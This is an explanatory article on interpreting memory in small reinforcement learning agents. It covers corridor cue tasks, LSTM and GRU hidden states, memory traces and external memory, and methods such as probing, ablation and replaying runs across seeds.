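# Interpreting small reinforcement learning agents with full access to their hidden states and memory

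## Small agents, their hidden states and what full access means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a few numbers, and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, which returns a new observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its behavior. Small agents are convenient for this because one person can train many of them, record everything that happens inside them and change any part.

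An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into action probabilities. Here the policy is a neural network, a set of simple units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on one number, their activation. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) trained policies with 100 units by default. The network's last layer computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, which the program uses to draw an action at random. If the observation is an image, the first layers are usually convolutional, meaning they slide small sets of weights across the picture. Each set produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with one value for each location.

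### A cue and a corridor

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor, receives a cue, left or right, and then walks ten steps to a junction, where it must turn to the side the cue indicated. Every stretch of the corridor looks the same, and so does the junction. Suppose also that one unit in the trained network takes the value +1 after a left cue and −1 after a right cue, and holds that value until the turn.

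This is a case of partial observability, where the current observation does not reveal everything needed to choose the best action. A policy that uses only the view at the junction can do no better than chance. An ideal reasoner would keep a belief state, the probability distribution over possible situations given everything observed so far. From the cue onwards, it would assign all the probability to one side.

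The example simplifies a real test from 2001. Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, gave an agent three digits at each step: 011 or 110 at the start, 101 in the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The reward was 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. Bakker varied the corridor length from 5 to 70 and trained ten agents at each length. The network had only 12 ordinary hidden units and 3 memory cells, but it could remember the starting digits long enough for all ten runs to succeed at every length up to 50.

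### How a hidden state carries the cue

A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself. The activations that it carries from one time step to the next are its hidden state, h. With o for the observation and a for the action, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write the process as

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)),  with a(t) drawn from π( · | o(t), h(t)).

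The function f computes the next hidden state from the current hidden state and observation, and the policy π gives the action probabilities. In the corridor, the cue arrives as o(0) and enters h(1). The network then has to preserve it through nine more updates, because the agent chooses its turn using h(10) and its observation of the junction, o(10). The weights inside f stay fixed after training, so anything the agent retains about the cue must be stored in h.

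In a corridor two tiles wide, an agent could remember a left cue without storing anything in the network, by walking on the left and reading the answer off its own position at the end. The invented corridor is one tile wide, so its agent can't do this. Li and colleagues cover such cases by treating the environment's state and the hidden state as one joint state.

A plain recurrent network has trouble holding a value for ten steps because it mixes its old activations through its weights at every step. If each step multiplies the stored cue by 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. The error signals that training sends backwards through the same steps shrink in a similar way, or grow rapidly if the factor exceeds one. Bakker used a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to get around this. An LSTM has memory cells whose content persists by default, plus gates,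 which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The input gate controls how much new content enters a cell. The forget gate scales what the cell already contains, so a value near 1 preserves it. The output gate controls how much of the content reaches the rest of the network. A simple solution to the corridor would open the input gate at the cue, hold the forget gate near 1 for ten steps and open the output gate at the junction. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) does much the same with two gates and no separate memory cell.

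An LSTM carries two sets of numbers forward, the cell contents and the gated outputs. While the output gate is shut, the cell can still hold the cue as +1 even though the output is 0. An investigator who saved only the outputs would wrongly conclude that the agent had lost the cue halfway down the corridor.

A hidden state can also carry information that stays useful for longer than a single cue. Researchers train a meta-reinforcement-learning agent on many related tasks so that it adapts to a new one through its hidden state, with fixed weights. For example, the tasks might be corridors in which the cue "left" sometimes means "turn right". If the agent receives its last reward as an input and keeps its hidden state from one walk to the next, it can work out which rule applies in a walk or two.

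### Other things that go by the name of memory

A memory trace, in the broad sense, is any information about past events that the agent's internal state still carries, such as the +1. Memory traces can also exist outside the hidden states.

Some agents have external memory: slots that the network writes to and reads from, separate from its recurrent activations. Bakker compared the LSTM with a table-based agent that had a single memory bit, which it could switch on and off and which formed part of its next observation. One bit is enough for the corridor, but this agent still did worst of the three systems compared. Bakker suggests this was probably because its learning method did not compute how past events affected performance. Having enough memory therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn to use it. Other designs give the agent a precomputed summary, such as the memory trace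 that Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025) define in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* as an exponentially decaying average of past observations.

Eligibility traces also carry information about the past, but the agent uses them only for learning, not for choosing actions. Bakker's training method kept one for every weight in the network. Each trace is a running, decaying total of how strongly its weight has recently influenced the output for the chosen action. When the reward turns out better or worse than predicted, the method changes each weight in proportion to its trace. Once the weights are frozen, erasing every trace halfway down the corridor does not change which way the agent turns, but erasing the hidden state leaves the agent to guess.

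Remembering a cue and learning which action deserves credit are separable problems. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) distinguishes them with two mazes that require equally long memory. In the passive maze, the agent receives the cue at the start and immediately loses reward for any wasted step, so it can learn from immediate feedback. In the active maze, the agent must first step in the wrong direction to reach the cue, and that step brings reward only at the very end, so training must connect an early action to a late reward. An agent that fails in the active maze may therefore still have a good memory.

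### Full access as five abilities

"Full access" means that an investigator can do all of the following.

1. Record every value. This covers each activation, gate and action probability at each step, along with the weights, and no measurement noise comes in.
2. Replay a run exactly. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training or test run. With the same weights, starting state and seeds, the agent walks the same corridor and makes the same turn. The seeds must cover every source of chance, including the drawing of actions and, in networks like those of Song and colleagues, the noise that the designers added to the units. Rounding can also differ between runs on parallel hardware, so a careful investigator checks that the replay matches.
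3. Set any value. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Resampling, also called activation patching, replaces some activations with those from another run, such as a walk that began with the opposite cue.
4. Know the true state of the environment. The simulator stores the cue, the agent's position and the correct turn, so the investigator can compare what the network holds with what was actually the case.
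5. Retrain with other seeds. The same recipe with different random starting weights gives a new agent, and the investigator can check whether a finding belongs to the task or to one lucky network.

The last ability is useful because networks that behave alike can still differ in their individual units. Song and colleagues trained six networks from different starting weights on a task that combined visual and auditory signals. The six behaved much alike, with thresholds for telling visual signals apart ranging from 2.08 to 2.28. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews evidence that networks with different seeds share overlapping patterns of activity across many units even where the individual units differ. A corridor agent trained from a different seed might spread the cue over thirty units and have no ±1 unit.

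Storage is rarely an obstacle. A hidden state of 512 units, recorded over 10,000 steps at 4 bytes per value, takes about 20 megabytes. An LSTM's second set of values doubles that. The mouse recordings in *Shallow recurrent decoders for neural and behavioural dynamics* come from probes with up to 383 electrode signals, each sampled 30,000 times a second. At two bytes per sample, a probe with 383 signals produces about 23 megabytes every second, and the researchers must still work out which neuron produced each spike.

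### Brains and closed models

Neuroscientists use a task quite similar to the corridor. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, trained 139 mice to turn a wheel according to whether an image appeared on the left or the right. Twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes and extracted 621,733 units of activity, of which 75,708 passed as well-isolated neurons. That is an average of 108 per probe, and most sessions used two probes, so the researchers could typically record roughly two hundred well-isolated neurons at once. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, have since used two of the newest probes to record an average of 1,139 neurons per session.

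Imaging can record far more neurons. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a microscope that recorded more than a million across the mouse cortex at once. The microscope detects calcium, which is a slow and indirect sign of electrical activity, as Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring* explains. Researchers can also intervene in living brains. The Allen Institute's *Neuropixels Opto sheds new light into deepest regions of the brain* (2026) presents a probe that records neurons and stimulates them with light at the same time.

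Neuroscientists can record from brains, but their recordings are incomplete and they cannot replay the same moment. *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* (2019) used tiny artificial networks as stand-in brains and found that recording a small fixed subset of units was not enough to reconstruct what the network computed, even for a simple task. Many recordings of different small subsets came close to a complete one, which is encouraging for neuroscience, although those networks had no recurrent connections. The inability to replay a moment is harder to make up for, because nobody can return a mouse to the exact state it was in before a decision, change one neuron and let the same second run again. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah adds in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that scientists in different places can study the same artificial network, whereas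 in animal experiments probes come out, animals die and neurons change.

Outsiders who can reach a model only through an interface lack most of these abilities, because they can only send inputs and receive outputs. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) showed that behavior alone can still put a lower bound on an agent's memory. Its method estimates, in bits, how much information the agent's past provides about its present action beyond what the current observation provides. Any agent with that behavior must have at least that much memory. In the corridor, with left and right cues equally common and every turn correct, the junction view provides no information about the turn and the history provides one full bit, so any such agent needs at least two distinguishable memory states. Because this result holds for every possible design, it cannot identify which unit to examine or show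 whether the network also stores things that never affect its actions.

A neuroscientist can attribute a puzzling result to a brain region that wasn't recorded. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, observes that someone with full access to an artificial network can't do this and may still fail to find a satisfying explanation. As a practical standard, she proposes that an analysis should yield a hypothesis about how the network works, and that a new experiment on the network should then test it.

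### Present, used and sufficient

Suppose an investigator records a thousand walks and finds that the unit's value is +1 after every left cue and −1 after every right cue. The investigator might then make three claims, but the recording supports only the weakest.

The information is present if someone can read the cue from the unit, and here the unit's sign is enough. When many units share the information, researchers usually train a linear probe, which is a linear model that estimates a chosen quantity from activations. If either method works, an outside observer can recover the cue, but the network may not use it.

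The agent uses the information if changing the unit changes what the agent does. The unit is sufficient if its value determines which way the agent turns at the junction, regardless of the other units' values.

Three made-up agents show how much these claims can differ. Let d be the score for turning left minus the score for turning right, so that the probability of a left turn is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). All three agents have d = 6 after a left cue. In the first, the unit copies the cue but has no connection to the action scores, and a different unit sets d. In the second, three units hold the cue, and each adds 2 to d or subtracts 2 from it. In the third, only the unit holds the cue, and it adds or subtracts the full 6. The investigator replays a walk with a left cue and changes the unit just before the turn.

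| Agent | Left turn, unit at +1 | Left turn, unit set to 0 | Left turn, unit set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected copy | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One of three carriers | 99.8% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Only carrier | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% |

A probe would score perfectly on all three agents. The unconnected copy is present but unused. The unit that is only partly responsible for the turn is present and used, but it does not suffice to determine the turn, since even at −1 the agent still turns left seven times in eight. An investigator who watched only a handful of turns could easily miss the unit's influence, which is a good reason to record action probabilities as well as actions. The unit determines the turn only in the last agent, and only at the junction. In mid-corridor, where the observation is different, the same +1 should not produce a turn.

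Many units in real networks carry information but have little effect on performance. Barrett and colleagues review experiments on image classifiers in which researchers deleted units and measured the loss of accuracy. How selectively a unit responded to one class of image had little relation to how much accuracy fell when it was deleted. Selectivity did correlate significantly with the largest loss on any single class, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22 in magnitude. These networks were classifiers, but the experiments gave little support to the same inference in agents, that a unit matters for the turn because it responds to the cue.

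The opposite mistake is to ablate a unit, see no change and conclude that the unit is unused. A fourth agent might have a spare unit that takes over whenever the main one is silent. Setting the main unit to 0 would then have no effect on behavior, but setting it to −1 would reverse the turn. Something like this may happen in animals. As Meshulam and colleagues note, researchers have sometimes silenced brain regions with decision-related activity without much effect on behavior, which suggests that other regions were involved. This is hard to follow up in a mouse, but in the corridor agent the investigator can replay the walk with the main unit silenced and see which other activations change.

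## Choosing a task, a network and a form of memory

To study an agent's memory, an investigator needs a task that the agent cannot do without memory. Partially observable tasks do not always meet this requirement. In *Semantic HELM*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) trained agents on six partially observable grid worlds and eight tasks in a simple 3D environment, and found that a policy with no memory could solve them all. In Avalon, a 3D survival game, a memoryless agent trained for 50 million steps scored about as well as agents with memory. A recurrent agent trained on such tasks may still carry plenty of information about the past, so an investigator could spend months decoding memories that the agent does not need.

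### Testing whether a task needs memory

In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose testing a task by training the same kind of agent with less and with more information about the true state, then comparing the rewards. They call the task memory improvable if the agent with more information does clearly better, because an agent with less could close some of the gap by remembering.

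One example is the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second version displays all earlier hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would provide. A third also reveals where the ships are. An agent with a good memory should do as well in the hardest version as agents do in the second, but usually not as well as they do in the third, because remembering past shots doesn't reveal ships that haven't been hit.

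The comparison can mislead if the two agents differ in other ways. Tao and colleagues tested agents on simulated walking robots with some sensor readings removed. Over 30 seeds, recurrent agents with the incomplete readings beat memoryless agents with the complete ones in most cases. Recovering the missing readings can't explain that, so the recurrent networks must have had some other advantage. A fair test would also give the complete readings to a recurrent network.

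### Tasks in which new information replaces old

A corridor with one cue passes the test, but it doesn't show whether a later cue could change the memory. A unit that jumps to +1 at the left cue and stays there might be a latch that the first cue sets permanently or a register that a later cue can overwrite. The two behave identically on every walk because there is never a second cue.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, built a task that separates retaining a memory from replacing it. Their Endless T-Maze joins corridors end to end. Each corridor begins with a new left or right cue, visible for one step, and the agent no longer needs the previous cue. The agent also observes how far along the corridor it is. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The corridors either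 all have the same length or have random lengths up to a maximum.

They compared an LSTM with three newer designs and a network without memory. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps a set of exponentially decaying traces. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix and adjusts at each step how strongly its entries persist. GTrXL is a transformer that uses stored activations from earlier steps. The table gives the share of episodes each network completed with a maximum corridor length of 10.

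| Agent | 1 corridor, fixed length | 5 corridors, fixed length | 1 corridor, random length | 5 corridors, random length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FFM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SHM | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| GTrXL | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| No memory | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

FFM and the LSTM are indistinguishable with a single corridor, but with five corridors of random length, one fails completely and the other never fails. Someone who studied only the single corridor would have no reason to suspect that the two memories work differently.

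Shchendrigin and colleagues describe their figures as averages over ten runs, and they give the LSTM's 0.69 success rate a standard error of 0.31. But ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above 0.17. The numbers fit two or three runs, all perfect except one. So probably no LSTM agent succeeded 69% of the time, and the dip is due more to one bad run than to a general weakness of LSTMs.

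Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's overall lead to its forget gate. To test this, they trained a plain recurrent network and a GRU on the fixed-length mazes and then changed the number or length of the corridors. The plain network handled few of the changes, the GRU handled more and the LSTM handled the most. This supports the idea that gates help, but the three networks differ in more than how they forget. A researcher with full access could test the forget gate's role directly by holding it near 1 in a trained LSTM and checking whether old cues begin to interfere.

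A task can also be too hard to be useful. In Color-Cubes, from the same benchmark, the agent must track colored cubes that jump around a grid. With three cubes, every agent scored zero, so there was no successful behavior to explain.

### How small the network can be

A smaller network gives the investigator less to explain, with fewer units to record at each step and fewer weights to examine afterwards. The number of weights grows much faster than the number of units. An LSTM layer with 128 units and the Endless T-Maze's three inputs has 4 × 128 × (128 + 3 + 1) = 67,584 weights.

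| Study | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Eberhard and colleagues | Predicting reward in a noisy random walk | 11 weights |
| Bakker | Corridor with one cue | 12 hidden units and 3 memory cells |
| Tao and colleagues | Simulated walking | 32, 64 or 256 units per layer |
| Song and colleagues | Decision tasks from neuroscience | 100 units by default |
| Shchendrigin and colleagues, LSTM | Endless T-Maze | 128 units, about 68,000 weights in the recurrent layer |
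| Shchendrigin and colleagues, SHM | Endless T-Maze | 512 hidden units, memory size 128 |
| Shchendrigin and colleagues, GTrXL | Endless T-Maze | 4 blocks of width 512, roughly 4 million weights for attention alone |

The last figure is an estimate that assumes a standard transformer layout. Researchers have also studied recurrent networks of one to four units, whose whole state can be shown in one or two plots, and a network of about 1.3 million weights that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

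Reward usually falls as the network shrinks. Tao and colleagues found that wider networks did better on the walking task, though each increase in width helped less than the one before. It is sensible to train networks of several widths and choose the narrowest that still shows the behavior of interest. A narrow network might earn the same reward as a wider one with a cruder strategy, so matching reward isn't quite enough. Comparing the networks' mistakes, or their success in corridors longer than any in training, would help detect such a difference in strategy.

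### Ordinary hidden states

In an LSTM or GRU, training determines what the agent stores and how, so the investigator has to find which units hold the cue. The designers of such networks mostly care about reward. For instance, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, replaced a GRU's hidden state with complex numbers, which have a magnitude and an angle. At each step the network multiplies this state by a matrix that preserves its overall length, so the multiplication itself does not make old information fade. They tested the design on tasks including a corridor of length 75, and report two to three times the GRU's reward in some environments.

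None of this makes the memory easier to read. An investigator who recorded only the magnitudes would miss anything the network stored in the angles. The alternative is to build an agent whose memory has a known meaning from the start.

### External memory bits

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) gave agents the kind of switchable memory bit that Bakker later compared with his LSTM. In one of the paper's tasks, a cart shuttles between a loading place and an unloading place but cannot sense whether it is loaded. The cart can solve the task with one bit, which it sets at the unloading place and clears at the loading place. It drives right while the bit is on and left while it is off.

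The investigator can read everything here, because the memory is a single bit and the policy is a table of observations and actions. But adding memory gives the agent more actions to choose from. With three movements and five bits, adding one switching action per bit gives 8 actions, but each switch takes a time step. If the agent instead picks a movement and the full new contents of memory together, it has 3 × 2⁵ = 96 choices.

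Learning to use the bits is also difficult, as Bakker's comparison showed. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give a further reason, which is that an agent can write anything to its bits, true or not. In their example, a force drags the agent down until it presses a button, and the bit should record whether the force is off. Early in training, the agent may write "off" without having pressed the button. This puts it in what looks like a promising situation, so the learning method may reward it for the false entry.

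Their remedy is a short list of past observations. At each step the agent decides only whether to add the current observation, which pushes out the oldest. The agent can therefore lose old observations, but every entry in the list is something it actually observed. On two grid-world memory tasks, agents with three slots learned good policies in all 30 runs, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones. On a set of hallway tasks, agents with six slots succeeded and the LSTM did no better than chance. The readable memory did not reduce performance here, but these tasks suit a list because a few past observations contain everything the agent needs. A list is a poor fit for a task that requires averaging hundreds of noisy readings. And when the policy that reads the list is a neural network, researchers still have to explain how it uses the entries.

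The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps facts in a graph and learns which of several named rules to apply when storing, forgetting or retrieving them. An investigator can see which rule the agent applied in each memory decision, but people had to write the rules first.

### Averaged memory traces

The averaged memory trace of Eberhard and colleagues involves no decisions about what to store. Write each observation as a vector y with one slot per possible observation, containing 1 in the slot for the current one and 0 elsewhere. The trace z starts at zero and follows

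z(t) = λ z(t−1) + (1 − λ) y(t),

where λ is a fixed number, at least 0 and less than 1, that sets the decay. An observation from k steps ago has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ. With λ = 0.9, the newest observation has weight 0.1, and older ones fade like the cue in the plain recurrent network: relative to the newest, an observation weighs 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50.

In the ten-step corridor, the slot for "left cue" contains 0.035 at the junction after a left cue and 0 after a right one, so the cue can be read directly, without a probe. But the policy has to turn that small difference into opposite actions, and after fifty steps with the same decay, the difference is seventy times smaller. To compensate, Eberhard and colleagues set the decay to λ = (k − 1)/k for a corridor of length k, which is 0.9 for ten steps and 0.98 for fifty. At the junction, the cue then has a little over a third of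 the newest observation's weight.

Eberhard and colleagues prove that the trace determines the entire history if the history is finite, λ is a rational number between 0 and 1, and no observation vector is a weighted sum of the others. The one-slot coding satisfies the last condition. Eberhard and colleagues also show that the result can fail if λ is irrational or the history is infinite. If λ is the irrational number for which λ + λ² = 1 (about 0.618), the history "A now, B before that, B before that" gives the same trace as "B now, A before that, A before that". With λ = ½, two different infinite histories can give the same trace.

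When λ is below ½ and the observations use the one-slot coding, no such collisions can occur, even for infinite histories. The newest observation has weight 1 − λ, which is more than the combined weight of all older ones, at most λ. The history can therefore be recovered by identifying the newest observation from the largest slot, subtracting its weight, dividing the remainder by λ and repeating. In practice, rounding limits how far back this works.

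This recovery procedure also connects the trace to a more familiar memory, a window of the last m observations. For λ below ½, Eberhard and colleagues prove that learning from traces is equivalent to learning from windows, both in what the agent can learn and in how much data their bounds require. The proof assumes a limit on how sharply the policy's predictions change with the trace. For larger λ, traces can be far more efficient: in the corridor, the complexity of learning grows exponentially with the corridor's length for a window, but only polynomially for a trace.

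Their experiments support this. In a random walk where half the observations were noise, a linear predictor needed 11 weights with a trace but 11ᵐ with a full window, and the trace gave clearly better predictions over 100 seeds. In long corridors, a neural network with two traces succeeded more often over 50 seeds than one that received the whole window.

The drawback is that the trace treats every observation alike. Take an Endless T-Maze with five-step corridors and λ = 0.9, and suppose the cues are left, left, left, right. At the fourth junction, the right cue has a relative weight of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The three left cues have weights of 0.35, 0.21 and 0.12, which add up to 0.68. A policy that only compared the two slots would therefore turn left, which is wrong. A faster decay would fix this for short corridors but lose the cue in long ones. An LSTM can avoid the problem by clearing its memory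 when a new cue arrives. FFM is related to the trace but more elaborate, and its collapse with random corridor lengths suggests that the problem occurs in practice, although other parts of its design might also be responsible.

### An estimate and its uncertainty

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) splits the recurrent state into an estimate and its uncertainty, and the policy reads both. RWKV is a recurrent network that trains nearly as efficiently as a transformer. The split is meant to separate cases that a single summary might blur, such as an estimate of 0.5 from two noisy readings and the same estimate from ten.

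Xiao tested the idea on a toy task, with a simplified stand-in for the full network. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and the agent receives noisy readings of it. The agent can wait, for a reward of −0.05, or guess, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The noise level is hidden and varies between episodes. Over three seeds, the agent earned an average of 0.919 with the split state and 0.924 with an ordinary summary. When the noise was higher than in training, it earned 0.650 with the split state and 0.643 with the summary. Both differences are smaller than the reported error, so the experiment does not show that the split helps or harms. The task is also a weak test of memory, because an agent with no memory earned 0.909.

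How much an investigator can learn from the second part depends on how it is produced. In this experiment it was a running statistic of the readings, so its meaning was fairly clear. In the full design, a learned layer produces it, and that layer is trained only by reward, so a number labelled "uncertainty" may not measure uncertainty. When Xiao added a training target that pushed both parts towards the correct values, the reward under higher noise fell to 0.634. With three seeds, this is only weak evidence that making the labels accurate lowers reward.

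### Memory stored as words

Semantic HELM stores the past as language. At each step, a pretrained model that relates images to text finds the words closest to what the agent sees. These words go into a pretrained language model, which compresses the sequence so far into a vector. The policy receives this vector together with a separate encoding of the current image. Training changes neither pretrained model.

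Anyone can read the list of words to check whether an important object entered the memory. But the policy uses a vector that is as hard to interpret as any other hidden state, so the words don't show what the agent retained or used.

The stored words can also be wrong without hurting the agent's performance. In a grid-world task where the agent had to remember whether it had seen a ball or a key, the system mostly stored the ball as "miner" and the key as "narrow". The agent still learned the task quickly because it only needed two different words, but a reader who took the words literally would have misunderstood the memory.

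With more realistic images, the words were mostly right and the agent did very well. In one test, the agent sees a stream of objects and must say whether each has appeared before, which can mean remembering up to 50 of them. Paischer and colleagues estimate that their agent needed about a hundredth as many steps as earlier methods. However, the agent is slow to run because every step passes through the language model, and with that model included, the system is no longer small.

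Readable memory helped in this system, but making the agent's perception readable too did not. When they replaced the policy's own image network with the pretrained one, so that words could describe that part of the agent as well, performance on the ball-and-key task dropped. Assigning words to images arbitrarily also hurt performance.

### Whether readable agents represent ordinary ones

An obvious objection to all of these designs is that the engineer decides in advance where the agent stores information. If an engineer builds an agent with a memory bit, finding the cue in that bit doesn't show where an LSTM would have stored it.

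I think the objection is right about where information sits, but less clearly right about the computation.

Maheswaranathan (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, compared thousands of networks of several common types, trained on the same tasks. The arrangement of activity often varied greatly between types, but the networks tended to share the same pattern of fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged, and of transitions between them. A corridor agent of any type might therefore have one fixed point for "left" and one for "right", even if the units involved have nothing in common. The study covered only ordinary recurrent networks, so it doesn't establish that an agent with external bits or stored words would share the pattern.

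FFM and the LSTM behaved the same in the Endless T-Maze with one corridor but differently with five, which is a reason for doubt. If two trained memories can differ that much even when their behavior matches, a hand-designed memory could differ more.

Readable agents are still useful for checking methods. An investigator can apply a decoding technique to an agent with a memory bit, without specifying which input is the bit, and check whether the technique identifies it. A technique that fails this test deserves little trust on an LSTM. However, the investigator has to study an ordinary hidden state to learn what form of memory training produces when nobody prescribes the format.

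### Checkpoints and seeds

Two more decisions are easy to make before training and hard to make afterwards. The first is to save checkpoints, copies of the weights taken at intervals during training. They let the investigator see when a memory appeared and whether the reward rose at the same time. They also preserve a good agent if further training makes it worse. Some runs by Peshkin and colleagues reached the shortest possible route and then drifted away from it. In a small recall task, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested one agent every 10,000 steps and saw it switch repeatedly between a perfect policy and one that earned nothing, so its final weights depended on when training happened to stop.

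A thousand checkpoints of the 128-unit LSTM layer take about 270 megabytes. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint also requires saving the optimizer's internal values and the state of the random number generator.

The second decision is to train several seeds. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained on one task learned a handful of distinct mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for a single task and training objective. The group of units that produced a slow rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest in run after run, while other features varied.

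The number of seeds needed depends on how rare a mechanism the investigator wants to detect. If one run in five produces an alternative mechanism, the chance of missing it is about 50% with three seeds, 11% with ten and almost zero with thirty. Failed runs are also worth keeping, because if a decoding method finds the same "memory" in an agent that turns at random, it has not found what makes the successful agents succeed.

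## Recording an agent and decoding what its hidden state holds

After training, the investigator freezes the agent's weights, runs it for many episodes and saves its hidden state at every step. The log should also contain the true state of the environment, which the decoder needs as training targets. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) logged more than 30 quantities per step for agents that forage in a simulated world, including position, hunger and the distance to the nearest predator. They could not log the exact locations of every tree, rock and lake, which limited what they could learn about navigation by landmarks. If the random seeds were saved, the investigator can replay a run to log a missing quantity, as long as the simulator can output it.

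Hidden states and true values must line up in time. In the notation used earlier, h(10) contains information from observations up to o(9), and h(11) also contains information from o(10). Someone who studies the agent's memory at step 10 but saves h(11) by mistake will decode the current observation and take it for a memory.

### Browsing the recording

A recording of the hidden state is a grid of numbers, with one row per unit and one column per time step. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built *DRLViz*, a tool that displays this grid in color next to what the agent saw and did. They applied it to an agent with 128 GRU units in a 3D game. The agent had up to 525 steps to collect four items in a fixed order, and collecting one out of order ended the episode.

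Three experts each explored the recordings for 35 minutes. One concluded that a particular unit responded to armor of either color, and also to having collected the green one. In the first episode the expert examined, the unit was negative until a green armor, the first item, came into view, and positive from then on. At first this looked like a record of having seen the green armor. But that episode had begun with a red armor in view, and in another episode, which began with no armor in view, the unit started near zero.

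With 128 units and many events per episode, some unit is likely to change around the time of an event by coincidence. Jaunet and colleagues therefore treat an apparent link between a unit and an event as a hypothesis to test outside the tool.

### Fitting a probe

An investigator can test a hypothesis about what the hidden state holds with a linear probe. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the cue was left, the probe computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w has one weight per unit, and b is a constant. The investigator fits w and b so that the result is positive for left and negative for right. For a numerical quantity such as position, the result is the estimate. Researchers have also used probes to look for plans, for example in a network that plays Sokoban.

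The investigator must fit the probe on some episodes and score it on others, keeping each episode entirely in one set. With 512 units, a probe can fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, to 513 typical hidden states, so a perfect score on the fitted data means little. In the corridor, the cue stays the same for the whole walk, and neighboring hidden states are often nearly identical. If individual time steps were split at random, step 6 of a walk could land in the fitting set and step 7 in the test set, and the probe could then succeed by recognizing the walk.

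The next step is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw observation, to find out how much of the score depends on memory. Halfway down the corridor, a probe on the raw observation can predict the cue no better than chance. If a probe on the hidden state scores 100% there, the hidden state carries a memory of the cue. If the target were whether a door is in view, both probes would score 100%, and comparing them would give no evidence of memory.

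An untrained network of the same design is a control for the effect of training. The investigator feeds it the observations from the trained agent's episodes, so both networks process the same histories. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes past inputs into its hidden state, and a probe can often recover them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes decoded a significant amount of information from random features.

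Training the probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can achieve by memorizing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models, Hewitt and Liang assigned random labels to words and defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

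When shuffling an agent's labels, it is best to move each episode's labels as a block, because shuffling them step by step would also destroy their pattern over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this control to sequence models, using ten shuffles and three seeds. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy with shuffled labels and at least 99.97% with the real ones.

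### Choosing a score

If a predator is near in 150 of 1,000 test steps, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 85% of the time without using the hidden state. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by computing accuracy separately for each label and averaging the results.

| Probe | Correct "no" | Correct "yes" | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 850 of 850 | 0 of 150 | 85% | 50% |
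| Reads the hidden state | 680 of 850 | 120 of 150 | 80% | 80% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless probe above the informative one.

For numerical quantities, a common score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On new data, a probe can score below 0 if it predicts worse than the average does.

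### When a probe fails

A low probe score is weak evidence that the information is missing. It only shows that a linear probe cannot decode the quantity at that point in the network (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

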